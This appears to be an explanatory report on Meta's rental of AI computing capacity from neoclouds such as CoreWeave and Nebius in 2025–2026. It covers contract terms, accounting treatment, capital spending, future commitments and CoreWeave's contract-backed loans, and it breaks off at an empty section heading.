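# Why Meta rents AI computing capacity from neoclouds: its contracts with CoreWeave, Nebius and others, 2025–2026

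## What neoclouds sell and how their contracts are counted

Meta builds some of the largest data centers in the world. In July, Meta (2026) told investors to expect capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of at least $130 billion for the year. It also rents computing capacity from much smaller companies, and in March 2026 it agreed to pay one of them, Nebius, up to $27 billion.

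Nebius is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centers that house them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training AI models and for inference, which means running a finished model. The business-news site Verdict lists Nebius, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe as the key companies and says many neoclouds began in cryptocurrency. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has also invested in neoclouds.

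### Cloud, neocloud and landlord

A general cloud such as Amazon's or Microsoft's sells GPUs as one product among many, alongside databases, storage and business software. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* describes neoclouds as a move away from that model toward infrastructure built for machine learning. Neoclouds also sell some services around the chips, usually including fast networking and monitoring tools, according to Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025). They differ from general clouds more in their customers than in their products. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to veda.ng, a technology site that cites CoreWeave's filing for its 2025 stock-market listing. Microsoft, like Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta, is a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers of its own. Some of the companies that compete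 with neoclouds are therefore also their biggest customers.

Verdict reports that neoclouds' GPU prices are two to seven times lower than hyperscalers'. This comparison is a weak guide to what Meta pays, because Meta negotiates its contracts privately and can also build its own capacity.

A landlord sells something much more basic. Meta may lease a whole data center and fill it with its own servers, or take space in a shared one, an arrangement known as colocation. Neoclouds do this too. Equinix, which is such a landlord, counts CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius among the companies with a presence in its buildings, so behind a neocloud's contract with Meta there may be another contract between the neocloud and a landlord. The usual division of labor looks like this, though individual deals vary:

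| | Meta builds | Meta leases a building | Meta rents from a neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Meta | Landlord secures the connection; Meta pays for electricity | Neocloud or its landlord |
| Building and cooling | Meta | Landlord | Neocloud or its landlord |
| Chips and servers | Meta | Meta | Neocloud |
| Network between servers | Meta | Meta | Neocloud |
| Running the hardware | Meta | Meta, with the landlord running the building | Neocloud |
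| AI models and data | Meta | Meta | Meta |

A general cloud that rents GPUs to Meta fills the same column as a neocloud.

The row for chips matters most for risk. BTW Media points out that a tenant can secure floor space years ahead without any guarantee that the space will suit the servers it later wants to install. A customer that rents finished capacity leaves that problem to the supplier, which also owns the aging chips when the contract ends. But until then, the customer pays for the kind of chip it ordered, even if a better one has come out.

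### A reserved-capacity contract, step by step

Large customers usually reserve a block of GPUs for years rather than renting them by the hour. They do this through two layers of contracts, and the upper layer is a master agreement. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, is public in redacted form. It covers security, privacy, ownership, liability and termination. It specifies no quantity of chips or total price, so Meta could in principle have signed it and bought nothing. CoreWeave uses master agreements with other customers too, including OpenAI, whose *Master Services Agreement* is for "bare metal" capacity, meaning physical servers that aren't divided up by a layer of the provider's software.

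Meta commits money through order forms, each of which is a separate purchase under the master agreement and prevails where the two conflict. Meta can order prepaid credits or pay for use on demand, but its large commitments are for what CoreWeave calls reserved instances, the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing equipment. CoreWeave treats the terms of every order form as confidential, so outsiders can read the master agreement's general terms but can't see the price, number of chips or delivery date unless one of the companies announces them.

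The general terms on delivery favor the supplier. CoreWeave is not liable for delays beyond its reasonable control, including those caused by a "regional shortage of adequate power", one of the likelier reasons for a data center to open late. Meta may cancel without cost and recover its prepayments if such a delay lasts long enough. It may also stop paying for services it is not receiving, but only after a set period, which suggests that it can still owe fees during a short interruption. CoreWeave redacted the length of both periods. An order form may well contain stricter terms on late delivery. BTW Media, writing about Meta's leases, notes that the cost of a late start depends on contract protections that Meta does not disclose in aggregate.

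Once the machines are running, CoreWeave has to keep them working materially as its documentation describes, avoid materially weakening security, and meet the service levels in an annex. It may take the service down for planned maintenance of up to 48 hours once a quarter, for shorter scheduled windows, and for emergencies, all without owing damages. If CoreWeave breaks its warranties, Meta's remedy is to terminate and get its prepaid money back, which would be little compensation if it needed the capacity for a particular training run. Neither side can claim lost profits from the other.

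The order form also sets the payment schedule for reserved capacity. Meta may pay in monthly installments, sometimes with a prepayment that the supplier can spend on construction. The only public billing rule is for on-demand use, which is billed monthly after the capacity is used. Meta cannot withhold or offset payments it owes because of some other dispute. If it fails to pay a certain number of times within a set period, CoreWeave can terminate without giving it another chance to correct the failure.

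Either Meta or CoreWeave may end the agreement if the other commits a material breach and fails to cure it, or enters insolvency proceedings. The termination section gives Meta no right to leave if it needs fewer chips than it expected. If Meta terminates for cause, CoreWeave refunds the unused part of any prepaid fees. If CoreWeave terminates for cause, Meta owes all the remaining fees on all its order forms, less whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the reserved servers or configuring them for someone else. Such contracts are called "take-or-pay" because the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. According to veda.ng, which cites the listing documents, CoreWeave's whole business depends on them.

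The agreement's transfer clause helps explain why a supplier wants such strict terms. Neither company may transfer the agreement without the other's consent, but Meta may not refuse if CoreWeave transfers it to an affiliate to finance an order form, provided the affiliate passes Meta's checks on new vendors. CoreWeave can therefore place a Meta order in a separate company and borrow against the payments Meta has promised, so the lender relies largely on Meta's credit.

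The master agreement has no end date of its own and lasts until the last order form expires or one side terminates it. It includes no general right to extend, so an extension requires an option in the order form, an amendment to that form, or a new order.

### Ten billion dollars over five years

Headlines about these deals usually give the committed value, which is the total a customer has agreed to pay over the life of the contract, usually on condition that the provider delivers working capacity. Suppose a customer signs a $10 billion contract at the start of 2026 for five years of service beginning in January 2027. Unless it prepays, the customer pays nothing until the service begins, and then pays $2 billion a year.

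Two common complications change the yearly figures without touching the headline. Half the capacity may arrive six months late, with its five years counted from delivery. Or the customer may prepay $1 billion at signing and have it credited evenly against later bills. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Cost, all on time | Cost, half of it late | Cash paid, with prepayment | Still to be delivered at year-end, all on time |
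|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 2028 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2029 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 2030 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2031 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2032 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is roughly what the supplier reports as backlog, which is revenue under contract that it has not yet earned. The $10 billion is a six-year total, so it is not directly comparable with the customer's capital expenditure for 2026, which is also the one year when the contract costs nothing.

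When a contract is announced as worth "up to" some amount, the customer may also end up paying less, because part of the sum may never fall due. Suppose $4 billion of the $10 billion is a backstop commitment, a promise to buy capacity that the supplier fails to sell to anyone else. If the supplier finds other buyers for all of that capacity, the customer pays only $6 billion, or $1.2 billion a year, and the announcement of "up to $10 billion" was still accurate. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a similar agreement, running through 2032, under which Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. A backstop is valuable to a supplier seeking loans, even if it never produces revenue.

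### Expense, lease or capital expenditure

How the customer accounts for the $2 billion a year depends on what it has bought. If it has bought a service, the fee is an operating expense, not capital expenditure, in the period when the customer receives the service. Any prepayment is recorded as an asset until then. Accordingly, in its third-quarter 2025 results, Meta (2025) listed "incremental cloud expenses" next to depreciation as a reason its expenses would grow in 2026.

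Some contracts called "cloud" contracts are leases in accounting terms. Under US rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls a particular, identifiable asset for a period of time, meaning it gets nearly all the benefit of the asset and decides how to use it. The customer does not have to own the asset. Reserved GPUs are a borderline case. Exclusive use points toward a lease, but specifying an amount and type of equipment is not the same as identifying particular machines. If the supplier is able to swap the machines and would benefit from doing so, the contract is for a service.

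Leases are either finance leases or operating leases. A finance lease resembles a purchase on credit because, broadly, the customer uses the asset for most of its useful life or pays nearly all of its value. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Five years is most of an AI server's working life but a small part of a building's, so leases of the same length can be classified differently. Both kinds go onto the balance sheet when the supplier makes the asset available, known as lease commencement. Until then, the customer records no lease liability, even if it signed the contract years earlier.

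The invented contract shows how much the treatments differ. The figures below assume payments at the end of each year, a 5% interest rate, and a fee that covers only equipment. The last row shows a purchase of the same equipment for its present value, excluding power and staff.

| Treatment | On the balance sheet at the start | Expense in 2027 | Capital expenditure in 2027, on Meta's definition |
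|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Nothing | $2.00 billion | None |
| Operating lease | $8.66 billion asset and liability | $2.00 billion | None |
| Finance lease | $8.66 billion asset and liability | $2.16 billion ($1.73 billion amortization, $0.43 billion interest) | $1.57 billion |
| Outright purchase | $8.66 billion asset | $1.73 billion depreciation | $8.66 billion |

The last column includes a finance-lease figure because Meta counts principal payments on finance leases as capital expenditure, along with its purchases of property and equipment. It counts the principal only as it is paid, so even a finance lease is spread over several years of capital expenditure. These payments were small in the third quarter of 2025, at $545 million against $18.8 billion of purchases, but leasing can still change the forecast. In January Meta (2026) gave an unusually wide range for the year's capital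 expenditure, $115 billion to $135 billion. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said one of the reasons was the timing and size of the leases Meta would sign.

Renting also reduces free cash flow, the measure many investors watch. Meta calculates it by subtracting purchases of property and equipment and finance-lease principal payments from operating cash flow. In that quarter, operating cash flow was $30.0 billion and free cash flow was $10.6 billion. Cloud bills are already deducted from operating cash flow, but renting lets the customer spread the payments over the life of the contract.

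### Commitments that have not begun

Before service starts, a large contract may appear only in the notes to the accounts. Meta's note for the end of March, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), lists three separate figures. The first is $182.88 billion for leases that Meta had signed but that had not commenced. These cover data centers, colocation space and some network equipment, and start at various dates up to 2036. The second is $237.67 billion for other non-cancelable commitments, which had nearly doubled by the end of September, as Rijo reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026). This group includes third-party cloud capacity, which suggests that Meta treats most of its cloud contracts as services rather than leases. The third is a contingent obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which shrinks if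 the provider sells the capacity to others. Meta does not include this backstop in its total of firm commitments.

Of the $237.67 billion in the March note, Meta expected to pay $42.25 billion in the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, which leaves about $148 billion for later years. Meta adds new contracts to the total when it signs them, and those signed in April 2026 alone added about $24 billion. Agreements without a minimum purchase are treated differently. Meta describes its long-term clean-energy contracts of this kind but gives no amount for them. Occasionally a future purchase affects the balance sheet early. One multi-year purchase agreement required Meta to set aside $5 billion of money-market funds, which it cannot use for anything else until it has met the obligation.

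Meta's total for non-cancelable commitments combines cloud contracts from every kind of supplier with orders for servers, data-center construction and consumer hardware such as headsets. Meta does not list neoclouds separately or split the total by supplier, so anyone who wants to know how much of it is owed to CoreWeave or Nebius has to work from what those companies announce.

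## Meta's capital spending, its commitments and the $600 billion pledge

Meta reported in January 2026 that its capital spending rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. It expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li attributed the spending to servers, data centers and network infrastructure. These figures exclude what Meta pays neoclouds for services.

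The table gives each quarter in billions of dollars, alongside operating cash flow and free cash flow.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 13.7 | 24.0 | 10.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 17.0 | 25.6 | 8.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 19.4 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 22.1 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 19.8 | 32.2 | 12.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 0.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 |

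The figures for both first quarters are the six-month totals minus the second-quarter figures. Operating cash flow for the latest quarter is the sum of the other two columns, which come from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Meta's capital spending fell in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, then rose 57% in the second. The slow start pushed most of the year's forecast spending into the second half.

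### The 2026 forecast

In October 2025 Meta gave no figure for 2026 capital expenditure, saying only that it would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount than in 2025. Meta published its first range in January 2026 and has changed it three times since. The latest range implies an increase of $63 billion to $73 billion, about twice the 2025 increase of $33 billion.

| Date | Range for 2026 | Midpoint | Change |
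|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | First range |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | Both ends up $10 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | Lower end up $5 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | Lower end up $5 billion |

Only the April change raised the top of the range; the July and October changes narrowed it. Meta (2026) attributed the April increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data center costs for capacity in later years. Belcourt, a stock-analysis site, takes the components to be memory chips. Most of the extra $10 billion therefore probably bought Meta no additional computing in 2026.

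Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To end the year inside the October range, it has to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth quarter, which is 41% to 70% more than in the third quarter. Anything above $51 billion would also be more than it spent in the first half of the year.

There is some reason to believe it. At the same point in 2025, Meta forecast spending of $70 billion to $72 billion, and the total came in slightly above that range. But that required only a modest rise in the last quarter. The timing of bills may help this time. Meta records capital expenditure when it pays, which can be after the equipment arrives. Its unpaid bills grew by $7.0 billion between December and June, according to the balance sheet it published in July. None of that growth appears in operating cash flow, which suggests that the bills were mostly for equipment and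 buildings. Meta will have paid some of them in the third quarter and may pay others in the fourth.

If Meta's spending falls within the range, the total for 2025 and 2026 will be $207 billion to $217 billion. Meta had spent $158 billion by the end of September.

### What Meta has said about 2027

When analysts asked about 2027 capital spending on the April call, Zuckerberg and Li gave no figure, but their answers suggested it would rise, according to *Meta's CFO Says "Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central"* (Bleeker, 2026). In July Meta still gave no guidance for 2027, but it described a race to build computing capacity over the next two years, according to *META (Minutes)* (DolphinResearch, 2026).

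Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha, quoted by Gerut, expects industry spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate from the middle of its 2026 range, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027. Meta has not committed to that figure, which is only an extrapolation. Its contracts offer firmer evidence about 2027, though they cover more than capital expenditure.

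### Free cash flow and the legal settlements

Meta's free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion, because capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion while operating cash flow rose by only $2.8 billion. According to the Hong Kong outlet now財經, in *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*, this was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares roughly 14 years earlier.

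Legal costs make the quarter harder to read. In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, most of whom had accused it of harming teenagers' mental health, and it took a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter. A charge reduces profit at once, but it reduces cash only when Meta pays. Rijo sets out the schedule from the quarterly filing:

- About $12.7 billion goes to the states in annual installments over ten years.
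- About $500 million resolves privacy claims, and $75 million covers the states' legal costs.
- A further $5.3 billion falls due only if certain conditions are met, which Gerut links to the cooperation of TikTok and YouTube.

If Meta had paid a tenth of the first sum and all of the second group before the end of September, it would have spent about $1.8 billion. Without those payments, free cash flow would still have been slightly negative. Meta also took $2.4 billion of other legal charges in the second quarter. If it had paid all of those in the third quarter too, free cash flow without any of these payments would have been about $2.1 billion, still $8.5 billion lower than a year earlier. Even on these deliberately generous assumptions, legal payments would account for only a third of the fall.

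The settlement matters much more in the profit figures. Operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion. Without the settlement charge, it would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts' Average* (2026). But Meta (2026) reported revenue growth of 26%, so profit grew more slowly than sales even without the charge. Excluding the charge, costs rose 36% and the operating margin fell from 40% to 35%.

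Infrastructure is part of the reason for that. Li attributed the second-quarter growth in costs first to employee pay, then to infrastructure, legal costs and the price of using other companies' AI models. Within infrastructure, Li listed depreciation, data center operating costs and spending on third-party clouds. Rented capacity first affects Meta's profits through this cloud spending.

Meta's depreciation will grow for years even if its capital expenditure stops growing. Meta recorded $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization in the second quarter of 2026, a fifth of its capital expenditure that quarter. It will deduct the rest of that spending from profit as the equipment wears out.

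In a separate case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta on October 21 to pay a $25 billion penalty over its handling of users' data, with interest of 15%, or about $3.75 billion, a year. The order came after the quarter had ended, so it did not affect the cash figures above. Meta has set aside an undisclosed amount and plans to appeal, and Rijo notes that it may have to post a bond or other collateral while it does so. If the penalty stands, Meta will have less cash for data centers and more reason to prefer contracts that spread payments out.

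Meta has already changed how it funds its spending. It bought back $26.2 billion of its shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, including $24.9 billion borrowed in the second quarter. In October it announced a new class of non-voting stock, which would let it raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

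Meta still had large reserves, with $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, about twice as much as in September 2025. It also held $13.8 billion of restricted cash, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier.

### Commitments of $825 billion

Meta's contractual commitments to future spending have grown much faster than its capital expenditure, which covers what it has already paid for. The table, in billions of dollars, separates leases that have not begun from other non-cancelable commitments.

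| End of | Leases not yet begun | Other commitments | Sum of the two | Part of "other" due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 182.9 | 237.7 | 420.6 | 47.7 |
| June 2026 | 279 | 349.3 | 628 | 81.7 |
| September 2026 | 355.7 | 454.5 | 810.2 | 121.4 |

The June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The September figures come from *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article includes the $14.7 billion backstop in its total of about $825 billion.

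News reports compared that total with July's figure of nearly $700 billion, which would mean an increase of about $125 billion. But the two aren't directly comparable, because the July figure included $68 billion of data center leases that Meta signed after the end of June and appears to have left out the backstop. From quarter-end to quarter-end, Meta's firm commitments grew by about $208 billion in the second quarter and $182 billion in the third.

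The growth began in 2025. OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments*, a data series drawn from Meta's filings, shows a rise from $28.0 billion to $81.2 billion in the third quarter of that year. OpenCapital labels these as commitments for later years, so the series may leave out payments due soon. Belcourt reports that multi-year cloud deals and infrastructure agreements drove a further increase of $107 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that figure is right, the total was about $131 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the following nine months.

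The payments are also due sooner than before. By September, those due in 2027 had reached $121.4 billion, not far below Meta's total capital expenditure for 2026. Adding this sum to a forecast of 2027 capital expenditure would count the payments for servers and buildings twice.

The commitments do not set an upper limit on spending either. At the end of June, Meta had to make $53.5 billion in non-cancelable payments over the rest of 2026, including its cloud bills. Its October forecast implies capital expenditure of $84 billion to $94 billion over the same six months. At least $30 billion of that must have come from orders that Meta had not yet placed in June or could still cancel, or from lease payments. The disclosed total is also low because Meta reports only the minimum it can determine for contracts with variable prices, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元*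 (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The leases run much longer, from just over one year to 30 years, and those Meta signed in July begin in 2027 and 2028. If the average lease lasted 15 years, $355.7 billion would come to about $24 billion a year once all of them had started. Meta does not publish the average, but the example shows why a total of $825 billion is less alarming than it looks beside annual revenue of well over $200 billion, since the lease payments are spread over many years. The long terms also add risk, because Meta will be paying for some of these buildings long after it has replaced the first chips it puts in them.

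Investors seem to have taken the commitments seriously. Meta's shares rose after it published its results on October 21, but fell by as much as 7.1% the next day, when the filing with the $825 billion of commitments was public. The annual price of insuring $10 million of Meta's bonds against default for five years rose to $119,300 (119.3 basis points), the highest since trading in that insurance began, according to now財經. The New Mexico penalty and the higher spending forecast were also recent news, so the commitments were probably not the only cause. The shares had already fallen 10% in July, before either the penalty or the larger total, as free cash flow shrank (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*).

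### The $600 billion pledge

Zuckerberg made the pledge at a White House dinner for technology executives on September 4, 2025. President Trump asked how much Meta would invest in the United States, and Zuckerberg answered at least $600 billion through 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Zuckerberg explained that he had briefed Trump on two figures, one through 2028 and a higher one through the end of the decade.

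Later that month, Li explained to investors that the $600 billion was the total for Meta's US investment plans through 2028, covering data centers and the cost of running its US business, including hiring. In November 2025 Meta put the pledge in writing, promising to invest more than $600 billion in the United States by 2028 in AI technology, infrastructure and a larger workforce.

Neither version mentions rented computing capacity. Under Li's definition, rented capacity probably counts, at least when the machines are in the United States, because a cloud bill is an operating cost, like a salary. Rent on a leased data center would count for the same reason. It is less clear how Meta treats money from its partners, such as the outside investors financing most of the Louisiana data center. If Meta counts both the partners' construction spending and its own later rent, it counts the same building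 twice.

How close Meta is to $600 billion depends almost entirely on which of these costs are counted. The table uses the October forecast for 2026. It shows Meta's worldwide spending because Meta does not report how much it spends in the United States.

| What counts | Total by the end of 2026 | Needed in each of 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure since the pledge (from October 2025) | $157–167 billion | $216–221 billion |
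| Capital expenditure since January 2025 | $207–217 billion | $191–196 billion |
| Capital expenditure and operating costs since January 2025 | About $450 billion | About $75 billion |

The last row adds Meta's total expenses to its capital expenditure, then subtracts about $45 billion of depreciation to avoid counting the same equipment twice. It uses Meta's July forecast of 2026 expenses, so it leaves out the August settlement.

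If the pledge is a promise to build data centers, Meta would have to raise its capital expenditure by at least a third from the 2026 level and keep it there for two years. The increase would have to be larger if Meta spends part of the money abroad. Growth at the rate Otto expects for the industry would be enough, but Meta would have to sustain it when its existing spending already exceeds the cash its business produces.

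Li's broader definition makes the pledge easy to keep. By that definition, Meta will spend about $280 billion worldwide in 2026. Even if only two-thirds of its spending since January 2025 was in the United States, it will have covered half of the $600 billion by the end of the year, and it could cover the rest by 2028 while cutting its US spending by a fifth. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of how much computing capacity Meta intends to build, and it doesn't indicate how much Meta intends to rent.

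The $825 billion of commitments also doesn't measure progress toward the pledge, because many of the payments fall after 2028 and the total is not limited to the United States. Another $600 billion figure has added to the confusion. Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist cited by 金融界, estimates that Meta's off-balance-sheet financing has grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion. His estimate concerns obligations Meta has taken on and is unrelated to Zuckerberg's promise to Trump.

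## CoreWeave: contracts signed from 2023 to 2026

Meta's contracts with CoreWeave total about $35 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026). Nearly all of that comes from two orders Meta placed in September 2025 and March 2026.

Meta and CoreWeave signed their master agreement in December 2023, before either of the two large orders. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, signed on December 8, and Kevin Salvadori, a Meta vice president responsible for its infrastructure supply chain, signed on December 10. The agreement did not commit Meta to buy anything. CoreWeave made it public only on September 30, 2025, as an attachment to its filing about the first large order, so it is unclear how much Meta rented in the 21 months between.

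A clause in the CoreWeave agreement helps explain the silence. It bars CoreWeave from using Meta's name, issuing press releases about the contract or even commenting on information that is already public. The main exceptions are disclosures required by law and a customer list that Meta has approved. CoreWeave's announcements about Meta therefore presumably had Meta's consent, and its announcements to lenders tend to omit the customer's name.

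### The orders of September 2025 and March 2026

Meta signed the first large order on September 25, 2025. It committed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 14, 2031, and got an option to expand the order substantially, with service running into 2032. Bloomberg reported at the time that CoreWeave would supply Nvidia GB300 systems, then the newest servers Nvidia sold.

Meta used an option of this kind six months later. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms that the two companies signed a new order form on March 31, 2026, and that Meta "initially committed" to pay approximately $21 billion. This sum covers new capacity through December 20, 2032, and additional capacity through April 10, 2032. Meta obtained the additional capacity by exercising an option in an earlier order form, almost certainly the one from September. Some of what looked like a new deal in April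 2026 was therefore an expansion that the companies had already provided for, though CoreWeave did not disclose how the $21 billion divides between the two parts.

The chips and their purpose also changed. CoreWeave (2026) announced that Meta would use the capacity for inference, and that it would be spread over several locations and include some of the first installations of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. Spreading the machines out suits inference better than training, because separate sites can answer separate users' requests, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data over a fast local network. CoreWeave has since announced that it was the first AI cloud provider to get a Vera Rubin system running. Neither company has published the number of chips in either order.

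| | Order of September 2025 | Order of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed value | Up to about $14.2 billion | About $21 billion |
| End of service | December 14, 2031 | April 10, 2032 (option) and December 20, 2032 (new capacity) |
| Chips | Nvidia GB300, as reported | A mix that includes early Vera Rubin systems |
| Right to expand | Option for more capacity through 2032 | None disclosed |
| Condition on payment | Delivery and availability of the service | Delivery and availability of the service |
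| Rough annual sum | $2.4 billion, 2026–2031 | $3.5 billion, 2027–2032 |

The annual sums in the last row are simple averages. The first assumes six years of payments beginning in 2026. The second spreads the new commitment over 2027 to 2032, the period reported by StorageNewsletter, a trade publication. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as CoreWeave installs more machines.

On these averages, Meta will pay CoreWeave about $5.9 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. This is equivalent to about 4% of the capital expenditure Meta expects in 2026 and almost half of the revenue CoreWeave expects that year. Meta could find another supplier at some cost and delay, but CoreWeave would struggle to replace the revenue.

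Meta's orders also make up a large part of CoreWeave's backlog. StorageNewsletter put the backlog at $99.4 billion at the end of March 2026, up from $55.6 billion six months earlier, and the March order accounted for nearly half of that increase. But CoreWeave reported a backlog of $132.5 billion for the end of September 2026, and Meta would account for only about a quarter of that even if CoreWeave had not yet delivered any of Meta's $35 billion in orders.

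### How a Meta contract becomes a loan

CoreWeave has to buy the servers before Meta pays to use them. It does not earn enough to pay for them itself, so it borrows most of the money. A contract with Meta makes borrowing cheaper because lenders can rely on Meta's payments instead of CoreWeave's own finances.

The best-documented example is an $8.5 billion loan that closed at the end of March 2026. In its announcement, CoreWeave called the customer only a "leading AI enterprise", but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified it as Meta and valued the contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. That is more than the September order alone, so the security may include the option that Meta exercised on March 31. The dates would fit, since the loan matures on March 31, 2032, ten days before the option capacity expires.

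CoreWeave began by borrowing through an indirect subsidiary, which CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) names as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII. The subsidiary took out the loan mainly to buy GPU servers and related equipment for one customer contract. The transfer clause in the master agreement with Meta allows this arrangement.

The $8.5 billion is a delayed-draw loan, which lets the subsidiary borrow in stages until June 2027 as it pays for equipment. The subsidiary pays a fee of 0.5% a year on the part it has not yet drawn. It could borrow about $7.5 billion at first, and the limit rises to the full amount as the equipment reaches "stabilization", which in such loans usually means that the machines are working and earning steady income.

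In return, the lenders receive a claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including the chips and its rights under the customer contract, and on the shares in the subsidiary itself. If the subsidiary defaults, they could take it over and keep the servers and the contract together, which would probably be worth more than selling thousands of used chips.

Once the machines are running, Meta's payments cover the subsidiary's operating costs and loan interest, and gradually repay the loan. The subsidiary can usually transfer any remaining cash to its parent company, subject to the lenders' conditions. Part of the loan has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, and part has a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

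If the subsidiary drew all $8.5 billion at 5.9% and repaid it in equal annual payments over five years, it would owe the lenders about $2.0 billion a year. If Meta's $19 billion also arrived evenly over five years, the subsidiary would receive $3.8 billion a year. The loan requires its cash income, after operating costs, to be at least 1.15 times its debt payments, or about $2.3 billion a year in this example. The subsidiary could therefore spend up to $1.5 billion a year on power, rent and staff and still meet this requirement.

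If only half the machines worked for a year and Meta paid only for those, income would fall to $1.9 billion, less than the debt payments even before operating costs. Meta's financial strength protects the lenders against the risk that Meta will not pay, but not against the risk that CoreWeave will not deliver. The lenders allowed for a slow start by not applying the 1.15 test until after June 2027, or until the subsidiary can draw no more money if that comes sooner.

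CoreWeave's guarantee to these lenders covers only specified "bad acts", which in loans of this type usually means misconduct such as fraud. If the servers earn too little to repay the loan, the lenders can take the subsidiary but have no general claim on CoreWeave. Even so, Moody's rated the loan A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), both well within investment grade. CoreWeave described it as the first investment-grade loan secured by this kind of computing equipment and a customer contract.

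CoreWeave's later loans show the value of having a customer like Meta. In May, it borrowed to fund contracts with "two large, non-investment grade customers". In August, it borrowed another $2.6 billion and said lenders were now willing to finance shorter contracts. If those contracts end before the loan is due, repayment may depend on whether CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to someone else.

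| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers behind the loan | Meta, as reported | Two large customers below investment grade | Contracts that may be shorter |
| Margin over SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Rating | A3 / A (low) | – | Ba2 / BB+ |
| Parent's guarantee | Limited to "bad acts" | – | Guarantees the debt |
| Required debt cover | 1.15 times | – | 1.35 times |

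On a loan of $8.5 billion, the May margin would cost $191 million a year more than the March margin, and the August margin $276 million more. The August lenders had a fuller guarantee from CoreWeave and required more spare cash, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), but they still wanted a much higher rate. Market conditions may explain some of the difference, but the quality and length of the contracts seem to have mattered more to lenders than CoreWeave's own promise to pay.

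Besides contract-backed loans, CoreWeave was using corporate bonds and convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, to fund the Meta expansion, Morningstar analyst Luke Yang told Fortune (2026) in April. Yang thought creditors were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds, citing the improving rates and ratings on CoreWeave's successive loans. That was a fair reading of the March loan, but within six months investors had become much less comfortable with CoreWeave's other debt.

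### The October 2026 sell-off

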